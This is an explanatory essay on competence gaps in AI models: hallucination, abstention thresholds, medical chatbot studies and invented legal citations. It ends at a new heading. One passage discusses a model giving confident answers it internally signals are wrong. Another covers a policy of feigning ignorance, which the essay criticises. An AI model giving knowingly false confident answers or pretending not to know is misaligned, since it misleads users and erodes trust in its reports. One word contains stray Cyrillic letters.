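# Gaps in AI Model Competence as a Safety Risk

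## What a competence gap is, and how it differs from misuse and misalignment

A competence gap is a kind of question or task on which an AI model is not reliable enough for how someone uses its answer. Such a gap can cause harm without ill will, as when a person asks a question in good faith, the model gives a wrong answer in the same tone as a right one, and the person acts on it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In one example, a user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Of three possible replies, OpenAI approves only the one that explains that the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. It marks the other two as violations. One says the pill looks like ibuprofen, a common painkiller, and the other says only "I can't answer that."

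The trouble with the guess is obvious: an unreadable label is no evidence for any particular drug, and the user may be about to swallow a blood thinner for a headache. The bare refusal is safer, but it wastes the situation, since the user is probably holding the bottle and could read the name off it in two seconds. (All this is an aim, and no evidence of how any model behaves. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not fully match the document, and in October 2026 it replaced the text with a version that it describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.)

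### Language models and hallucination

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It builds its answer by picking one piece at a time. Many models also accept images. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text until its probabilities resemble the patterns in that text. In post-training, they refine this base model so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

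Neither stage guarantees that what the model says is true. A plausible but false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Each reply is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with no sign that it may be wrong. If the model had added "I'm not certain, but", the same wrong answer would have been a hedge, because it would have come with a warning.

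A competence gap is a model's lack of competence on a class of questions, such as the birthdays of moderately well-known computer scientists. The gap exists even if nobody asks those questions, whereas a hallucination is a single output.

### Reliable enough for what?

A competence gap depends on both the model and what it is used for. Suppose a model gives the right dose of a common medicine 95 times in 100. That is excellent for a pub quiz, but one wrong answer in twenty is alarming for a parent measuring out a dose.

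A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *G* what the user gains by acting on a right answer, and *L* what the user loses by acting on a wrong one. Acting on the answer pays, on average, only if

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, anything better than a coin toss will do. If it costs 99 times as much, the model has to be right more than 99% of the time. The limit of competence is the line between what a model does reliably enough for a given use and what it does not, and by this reckoning the line moves whenever the stakes do. It also moves when the user can check. A programmer who runs generated code against a set of tests catches many errors before they cost anything, which shrinks *L*. The parent has no such test. (The inequality is crude. It treats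 doing nothing as the only alternative, and it puts gains and losses on a single scale, which is a doubtful exercise with a child's health on one side.)

If the pill really was ibuprofen, the guess was right, but the gap is still there because *p* applies to a kind of question rather than to a single instance. Someone who guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, but a correct guess doesn't mean they knew the date.

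The kind of case must be one that a person could recognise before knowing the answer, such as an illegible label, a rare disease or an event more recent than the training data. If the kind were defined as "blurry bottles that happen to contain ibuprofen", a guess of ibuprofen would be right every time. The same reasoning prevents a good model from being judged unfairly, since one mistake in a thousand does not reveal a gap if the use can tolerate that error rate.

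Defining the kind of task too broadly causes the opposite problem. Competence isn't a single quantity, so a model could prove hard theorems and yet do poorly at open-ended work, such as deciding which research question deserves a year of effort. Even if its error rates were equal in both tasks, it could have a gap only in choosing questions, because a program can check a proof line by line, while a bad choice of question may take the whole year to become apparent. According to heise online's February 2026 summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report found some of the greatest progress in mathematics, programming and the natural sciences, but also found that general-purpose models still failed at tasks as simple as counting objects. In people, abilities tend to go together, so a user who has just watched a model do something brilliant will naturally expect it to be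 good at other things too.

### Where gaps come from

OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, and with a little regrouping they give five sources of competence gaps.

- Missing knowledge. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a standard procedure computes from any piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may have memorised it. The hash of "gremlin" is another matter, and OpenAI wants a model without it to recommend a dedicated tool instead of making up a string.
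- Weak reasoning, where the question contains everything necessary and the answer is wrong anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3.
- Outdated information. A model that relies on Paraguay's 2022 census will put the population at 6.1 million. OpenAI's preferred reply, after a web search, is an estimate of nearly 7 million for January 2025.
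- Facts that the user left out, as with the pill bottle, or with a question about colleges in Rochester from someone who doesn't mention whether they mean New York or Minnesota.
- Questions that nobody can answer, such as what a share will cost next year, or why one company wants to buy another when neither has given a reason.

The sources are worth separating because they call for different remedies. A web search can correct an outdated population figure but does nothing for the miscounted letters. A better model would probably count the letters correctly, but neither it nor a pharmacist could read a truly illegible label. Although the model is not to blame for the label, an answer based on it is still unreliable, and the user acts on that answer.

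Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on when models should decline to answer, draw the lines by where the reason lies. Some reasons lie in the query: it is ambiguous, it lacks context, or it goes beyond what any human or model could know. Others lie in the model, which may be likely to get this particular question wrong. The remaining reasons lie in human values, and cover answers that would endanger someone's safety or privacy, as well as requests for the model's personal opinions. They put the scheme into a formula. For a query *x* and a candidate answer *y*, the system declines (*r* = 1) or answers (*r* = 0) as follows:

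$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(x)<\theta_a \text{ or } c(x,y)<\theta_c \text{ or } h(x,y)<\theta_h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *a* scores how answerable the query is, *c* how confident the model is in its answer, and *h* how well the exchange accords with human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the system's designer sets a threshold θ for each. If any score falls below its threshold, the system doesn't answer. The pill bottle example fails on *a*. The birthday question passes on *a*, since Kalai's family could answer it, but ought to fail on *c*. A request for a working bomb design may score high on both *a* and *c* but fail on *h*.

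That last case is a competence refusal, in which the model refuses because it is unreliable on the question, not because the information is dangerous. Only *a* and *c* can trigger one. The formula has no term for the stakes, so a designer has to account for them by setting θ<sub>c</sub> high for doses and low for film trivia. The fraction *L*/(*G*+*L*) is one way to choose the threshold. *c* is useful only to the extent that the confidence score matches the model's actual accuracy, a match researchers call calibration.

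Wen and colleagues use "abstention" broadly, to include hedges and safety refusals. For competence gaps, a narrower sense is more useful: declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no knowable answer. Over-abstention is declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. Unless the model's confidence scores are perfect, a strict threshold for answering will cause some over-abstention.

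### Misuse, misalignment and lying

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the risks of AI largely by who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend; more loosely, it pursues a wrong aim. They reserve the word "mistakes" for harm that follows directly from a few outputs when the system did not know what those outputs would lead to. Their example is an AI agent in charge of a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. (Their remaining category, structural risks, covers harm from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, with no one of them at fault.)

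Harm from a competence gap is normally classed as a mistake. A rough test for distinguishing a competence gap from misalignment is to imagine the same model with more ability. More ability should narrow a competence gap, but it would make a system with a wrong aim better at pursuing that aim. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among their remedies for mistakes.

The test does not cleanly separate competence gaps from misalignment. Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment include a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are incorrect. From the outside, this looks exactly like a confident error. The difference is whether the system knows the answer is wrong, and Shah and colleagues use "knows" so broadly that even an "instinctive" bias from training can count. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activations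 carried signals about whether its answers were accurate. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had such a signal that "15 June" was wrong, but gave the date anyway because training had rewarded answers over admissions of ignorance. It is probably best to count two faults in that case. Not knowing the birthday is the competence gap, and the unwarranted confidence is a further defect that might qualify as misalignment on the broad reading of "knows". Shah and colleagues allow for this, since they do not present their categories as mutually exclusive.

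Other sources draw these lines differently. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Competence gaps would still be a separate category, because they involve no bad intent from either the user or the model. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec separated "misaligned goals" from "execution errors", such as wrong medication doses. The 2026 version merges them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, would prefer to reverse that change. The International AI Safety Report has a similarly broad heading, "malfunctions", which covers both unreliability and loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

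Lying is easier to distinguish from a competence gap, at least in principle. OpenAI defines a lie as either an intentionally untrue statement or the deliberate withholding of something that would materially change the user's understanding. An honest error is neither. However, the same document includes an exception that makes the model imitate a competence gap. When a straight answer would give away dangerous information and a refusal would itself confirm a suspicion, OpenAI wants the model to answer as if it did not know. For example, if a user fishes for confirmation that certain chemicals make a weapon, the model should reply that it isn't aware of any such application. OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use, which limits the damage, but the exception still gives everyone slightly less reason to believe the model when it says it doesn't know.

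### Epistemic trespassing

People overreach too. Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for cases where thinkers who are competent in one field pass judgment in another where they are not (Ballantyne, 2019). Ballantyne's leading example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who went on to claim that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When studies found no such effect, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

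Ballantyne holds that an expert needs both enough relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A trespasser may lack the evidence, the skill, or both. This distinction fits language models rather well, since missing or outdated knowledge is a problem of evidence and weak reasoning is a problem of skill. Ballantyne also reaches the same conclusion about lucky guesses: a trespasser who happens to be right is right by luck.

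But the two ideas differ when good reasoning leads to false conclusions. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert despite his many false views about physics, because Newton had the evidence and skills that his time allowed. By that standard, a model that reasoned perfectly from misleading evidence would be competent, but it would still have a gap for a user about to act on its answer. The two ideas also treat stakes differently. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic with a fairly reliable five-minute test for an engine fault and another test that takes several hours. He argues that the mechanic may reasonably believe the quick result, and that if circumstances call for the long test as well, the reasons are practical and not epistemic. The definition of a competence gap includes those practical reasons.

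Ballantyne suspects that clever people often trespass on other fields because they assume their skills will carry over. Skills sometimes do carry over between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. Drawing on later psychological research, Ballantyne argues that skills are harder to transfer between whole fields, where nobody may have spelled out the shared principle, and that many people who fail at this believe they have succeeded. With a language model, the user may be the one who makes this mistake, by assuming that a model that is good at proving theorems also gives good career advice.

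The comparison shouldn't go much further. Pauling had a home field and a reputation, and he volunteered his opinion, whereas a general-purpose model has no home field and answers because somebody asked. Ballantyne finds trespassers immodest or arrogant, but it would be odd to criticize a program that way when a company chose how to train it and where to deploy it. His remedies apply to models better than his criticisms do. He suggests acquiring the missing expertise or retreating to a narrower question within one's competence. A model can run a search, or it can explain what ibuprofen is for and add that it cannot tell whether this bottle contains any. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that relevant skills and evidence excuse trespassing more often than most philosophers allow, provided the trespasser has a good sense of how and to whom to defer. The nearest equivalent for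 a model is to refer the question to a person or service better able to answer it.

### Competence without a licence

Much of the advice people want from models is regulated advice, such as a diagnosis, which is fitted to one person's case and requires a licence by law or custom. A model's lack of a licence is not in itself a competence gap. Ballantyne distinguishes expertise from the credentials that let someone speak with authority, and that distinction is useful here. A licensed family doctor, for example, may lack expertise in a rare tropical disease.

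Suppose a model diagnoses more accurately than most doctors but has no licence. Wherever that accuracy is enough for the patient's purpose, the model has no competence gap. If it still declines because the law reserves diagnosis for doctors, it is declining because of a rule about who may give advice, not because it lacks competence. The rule may still be a good one, because doctors have legal duties and can lose the right to practise, so a patient who is harmed can hold someone to account. That argument would apply even if the model made fewer errors than any doctor.

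A model that is "more accurate than most doctors" may still be unreliable for a particular patient. The claim describes an average over some set of cases, and if those cases included every relevant finding, the average is a poor guide to how the model will do when a patient forgets to mention a blood thinner. The claim also compares the model with doctors, but the patient needs to know whether the answer is good enough to act on. For a disease that most doctors miss, a model could beat nearly all of them and still be wrong half the time. Referral may not help much in that case, because there may be hardly anyone better to ask, and the most useful reply is probably a hedged answer that states the odds plainly.

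## Confident errors in medicine

Much of the evidence of harm from competence gaps comes from medicine, where many people now consult chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

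Hallucination explains only some of the cases in which a medical conversation with a model ends badly. The model can make a confident error, such as mistaking a brain haemorrhage for a tension headache. It can also omit the one fact that mattered from an answer in which every sentence is true. In other cases, the model gives the right answer, but the user misses it or prefers a wrong one given alongside it. Abstention, in which a model withholds answers it doubts, deals mainly with confident errors. It doesn't stop the model from giving true but incomplete answers or users from misreading good ones.

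### Two patients

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood seemed to contain far too much chloride, but high levels of bromide cause falsely high chloride readings with the usual laboratory method. His doctors found that his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

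For three months, the patient had been eating sodium bromide he bought online instead of table salt. He had read that salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and noticed that all the advice was about cutting sodium, so he experimented on himself by cutting chloride. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks after he went home.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what ChatGPT wrote. They could only infer from the dates that the version was 3.5 or 4.0. The man remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think the reply probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

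If the man got something similar, the answer was arguably not false at all. It was a reasonable answer to a chemist, and the person reading it was planning his meals. That makes it an omission, and one that a confidence score would probably have let through, since a model could be quite sure that bromide substitutes for chloride and be right. Asking "What do you need it for?" would have done more good than any amount of caution about the chemistry. (The chatbot may not deserve all the blame either. The man distilled his own water and kept to a vegetarian diet so restrictive that he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. He might have found his way to bromide without help.)

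OpenAI first responded by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its products are not meant for diagnosis or treatment, as quoted in Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. It also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Chatbots may no longer make that particular mistake. In October 2026 Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots, and none of them repeated it. Illingworth instead criticized what the answers left out. One writer's informal check is weak evidence, but it fits the reading of the original case as an omission.

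In the second case, Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old former psychologist from County Kerry in Ireland, had a sore throat and then trouble swallowing. ChatGPT told him cancer was "highly unlikely", according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. Months later he learned that he had stage-four cancer of the oesophagus. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents classes this as indirect harm to health in *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025).

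Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Told a Man His Symptoms Were Fine* traces the story to an interview Tierney gave the Daily Mail. Retellings disagree on an important point, whether he had sought medical care before consulting ChatGPT. In Mathrubhumi's version, he consulted ChatGPT instead of a doctor and blamed the delay on a "systemic male belief" that he didn't need medical attention. In MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors*, he had already been to hospital, where staff sent him home with reflux tablets. If that is right, the chatbot reinforced a misjudgment clinicians had already made.

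"Highly unlikely" may even have been a fair estimate, because this cancer is rare in people of 37. Suppose the chance was 1 in 200. Someone who stays at home assuming "it isn't cancer" is then right 99.5% of the time. By the inequality for acting on an answer, staying at home is still the wrong choice if missing a cancer is more than 199 times as bad as wasting an afternoon at the doctor's, which it surely is. So the reassurance could have been well calibrated and still have been terrible advice. The answer should have included a warning that trouble swallowing needs a doctor's attention even when the likely cause is harmless.

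Cases like these show that something can happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the conversations that went well. They also seldom settle what the person would have done without a chatbot. Other cases point the other way, though there is no sensible way to weigh the one below against Tierney's. Doctors told Lauren Bannon, a 40-year-old in the United States whose fingers had stopped bending properly, that she had rheumatoid arthritis, although her tests did not confirm it. ChatGPT then helped her uncover a hidden cancer, according to TRT Balkan's *How ChatGPT helped one woman uncover a hidden cancer* (2025).

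### Answers graded by experts

Measuring an error rate requires grading a known set of answers. One study that did this found about 20% of answers highly problematic, and another found about 24% inaccurate, but both figures need explanation.

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller et al., 2026) reports a February 2025 test of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Each chatbot answered 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field graded the answers. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to harm or a useless treatment. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition.

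These were not ordinary questions. Tiller and colleagues wrote them to strain the models towards misinformation, and they concede that this may overstate how common bad answers are, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. So the study gives a fair idea of how the chatbots of early 2025 behaved under pressure, and a poor idea of what a typical user got. (The figure for Grok in BMJ Group's press release, 29 highly problematic answers out of 50, is almost certainly a slip. It would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots together, which would make Grok a far wilder outlier than the z-score of 2.07 in the paper. Twenty-nine is more likely its total for both grades of problematic answer.)

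The chatbots answered confidently throughout, added few caveats, and almost never declined to answer, even at the limit of their competence. They refused only twice in 250 attempts. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

The 24% figure comes from a week-long competition at an American university in autumn 2024, described in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-four students and staff asked chatbots about real or imagined health problems and submitted 212 answers. Nine physicians rated them, with one physician per answer. An answer counted as accurate if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for validity, and 76.2% did. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 140 of the answers, so the average mostly reflects that one model, which has long been superseded. GPT-4o reached 84.6%, but on only 26 answers.

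The organisers also offered $1,000 for the submission with the highest harm ratings, as well as prizes for the best answers. People looking for bad answers will find more of them than ordinary users with a health question would, and the prizes for good answers have the opposite effect, so it is hard to tell whether the overall error rate is too high or too low. Penn State's press release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, puts the error rate at roughly double that of human physicians, but no physician answered the same questions in the competition, so the physician error rate must come from another source.

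In the same data, the physicians gave 32.7% of the answers a harm score of 3 or more but failed only 23.8% on validity, so at least 8.9% passed on validity but were still potentially harmful. For GPT-3.5, the gap was at least 20%. A score of 3 means "average" harm, which is hard to interpret, but omissions would produce this pattern. Mingole and colleagues also gave the models a medical curriculum to consult. A panel of seven medical professionals and trainees preferred Gemini and Llama without the curriculum, and had no significant preference between the two versions of the ChatGPT models. If missing textbook knowledge were the main problem, the curriculum should have helped.

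*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos et al., 2025) probably comes closer to ordinary use. A team of physicians evaluated 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions of the sort that patients ask. Problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe ones from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama, as summarised in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*. The "problematic" and "unsafe" rates differ enough that a headline quoting only one can mislead.

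All those models date from 2025 or earlier, and results on newer ones are patchy. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 chatbot answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, though the graders judged none potentially harmful. Four of the eight came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, with none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. These results are encouraging, but the study covered only eleven answers per chatbot, all about one joint. Invented references have been a more persistent problem. In the rosacea comparison, between 18.2% and 50.0% of the references from ChatGPT-5.2 did not exist, depending on the set of questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful but much safer than inventing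 them. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### What happens when people use the answers

A model's wrong medical answer does harm when a patient acts on it, and grading the answers alone does not show what patients will do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how ordinary people use models to make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in Britain played the patients. The trial randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before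 it answers), or whatever they would normally use at home.

When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly used search engines and their own knowledge, chose the right action just as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

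GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers to the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of the transcripts of its conversations with people. Some of that drop came from what the users typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. Doctors deal with this problem by asking for the missing information. The technology site Stuff reports a similar pattern in a study of 21 models in JAMA Network Open. Given only age, sex and symptoms, the models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy rose above 90% when they were given examination findings and laboratory results.

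The rest of the loss, from 65.7% down to about a third, happened after a relevant condition had appeared on the user's screen. It would be a little unfair to blame this entirely on users misunderstanding a right answer, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of them were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so people picked from the suggestions only slightly better than chance, and nothing in the answers seems to have helped them tell the good suggestions from the bad. Some people will rely on a confident tone even when it never varies and so carries no information. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

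The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) recounts a straightforward confident error by GPT-4o. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One wrote of "the worst headache ever", sudden and with a stiff neck, and was correctly advised to go to an emergency room. GPT-4o attributed the other user's symptoms to migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and a dark room. It also advised consulting a professional if symptoms persisted, but that caveat would not have got the user to hospital that night.

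The trial may not reflect how real patients use chatbots, because its participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each. A frightened person might describe a headache more carefully, or less. The models are from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, though perhaps not with users. On the most important decision, where to go for help, participants using chatbots did no worse than the control group did with a search engine. But the trial does undermine the практice of inferring safety from exam results. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. Language models acting as patients were a poor substitute for the human participants, since they did better and their scores barely predicted how people did.

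### Missed emergencies

In a 2026 study, ChatGPT Health failed to send 51.6% of emergencies to the emergency department. A team at Mount Sinai in New York, led by Ashwin Ramaswamy, wrote 60 cases, and three physicians set the correct level of urgency. The team presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance. ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma case, however, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting.

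In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the released data and found that the 51.6% represents 33 of 64 answers. Those 64 answers came from four case descriptions, the only ones of the 60 for which "emergency department now" was the sole correct answer. Each of the four describes either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when insulin runs short. ChatGPT Health got three of the four right when given the plain version of each description. The prompts also required the model to answer with a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions, which a doctor would do first.

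Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the original cases through six other models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Here is how often the models rated those four emergencies too low:

| How the question and answer were framed | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in prose | 50% |

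The medical facts were the same in every row. In the group's first experiment, on an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it answered by letter and in 25 of 25 when it answered in free prose. On the original cases, the models scored worse in prose. All the prose answers that counted as failures advised the patient to see someone the same day, which the graders (two language models) classified as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many prose answers also made the next step depend on something the patient should check or report, which a single-message test cannot follow up.

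So 51.6% is not the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses, but the result is not entirely an artefact either. "See someone today" is poor advice for a person whose breathing is failing. The Mount Sinai team also found that the product's suicide crisis line alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they meant to hurt themselves. That finding does not depend on whether answers are given as letters or prose.

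Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. It rated 12.5% of emergencies too low, all in prompts that gave symptoms without examination or laboratory data. It also rated 68.0% of the cases suited to home care as more urgent than they were, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. A tool can avoid missed emergencies by sending everybody to hospital, so its rate of missed emergencies should be judged together with its rate of false alarms.

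### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that a language model can reduce medical errors comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and raises an alert when something looks like a mistake, leaving the clinician to decide what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the tool. Independent physicians who graded the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The results call for some caution because OpenAI took part in the study, and fewer graded errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

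AI Consult used GPT-4o, one of the models that helped the British volunteers so little. In Nairobi, a clinician had examined the patient, written down the relevant facts and could reject a bad suggestion. The trial by Bean and colleagues lacked more or less all of this. The same model can have a competence gap when a worried student relies on it but not when a clinician uses it to check a decision.

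OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations. The marking criteria, written by 262 physicians, award points for things like a necessary warning and deduct them for things like a dangerous claim. The score is the points earned as a share of the points available. GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 scored 60%. On a subset of 1,000 harder conversations, o3 scored 32%, and in August 2025 OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-5. This is substantial progress for about a year. Models also earn credit for asking the user for missing context, so the benchmark penalises some omissions that a plain accuracy test would overlook. But a language model does the marking, and the benchmark doesn't test whether real patients understand the replies, which is where the British trial found many of the problems.

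### How much abstention could have prevented

None of these studies measured what would have happened if the models had declined to answer, but some of them allow a rough upper limit on how much that would have helped. In the British trial, at least 65.5% of the people who used GPT-4o failed to name a relevant condition. The model never mentioned one in 34.3% of the conversations, so declining to answer or referring the user elsewhere could have addressed about half of the failures at most. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 34.3% trace back to symptoms that the user never mentioned, and in those cases a question would have been better than a refusal. In the other failures, a relevant condition was already in the conversation. Withholding the weaker suggestions while keeping the good ones might have helped in some of these cases, but only if the model could tell them apart.

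In the audit by Tiller and colleagues, a perfect filter would have stopped all 49 highly problematic answers, while a blanket refusal would also have stopped the 126 answers that the experts found nothing wrong with.

Refusing to answer might have helped only one of the two patients. A model that declined all questions about chloride substitutes would have spared the man with bromism, unless he then found the same suggestion through a search engine. Tierney needed a referral, and a bare "I can't answer that" might have left him still convinced that his sore throat was nothing serious.

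Jia and colleagues report that OpenEvidence declined to answer 65 of the 960 triage prompts (6.8%). All 65 described cases that should have been managed at home or at a routine appointment. The system answered every emergency prompt, including those it got wrong.

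## Confident errors in law and finance

The record of chatbot errors is much fuller in law than in medicine. A confident legal error often ends up in a court filing, where the opponent has an incentive to look for mistakes and a judge may describe them in a public decision. Bad medical advice usually stays in a private conversation. The record for finance is thinner than either, but that doesn't show that chatbots make fewer errors there.

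### Invented citations

The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with made-up quotations. American courts decide cases largely by following earlier decisions, so citing invented ones misstates the law. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

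The lawyers made it worse. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, they stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the problem came up, according to the entry by Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. (The copies are a good illustration of why a second answer from the same model is a poor check on the first.)

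Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started his database of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A decision qualifies if the court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the opposing party isn't enough. Charlotin includes some decisions even though nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call. Most of the hallucinated material is fake citations, but models also invent facts. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, and the state's high court fined the lawyer who submitted it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

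Most of the people caught in the United States were representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found that they accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59%), while lawyers accounted for 587 (39%). The lawyers' share is still uncomfortable, since clients pay them partly to check citations.

Penalties are usually modest. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, which can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but still granted part of what he had asked for. Lawyers who hide the problem tend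 to receive harsher penalties. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026 and added that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. The Ninth Circuit, also a federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and made a similar remark.

### Why the count is not an error rate

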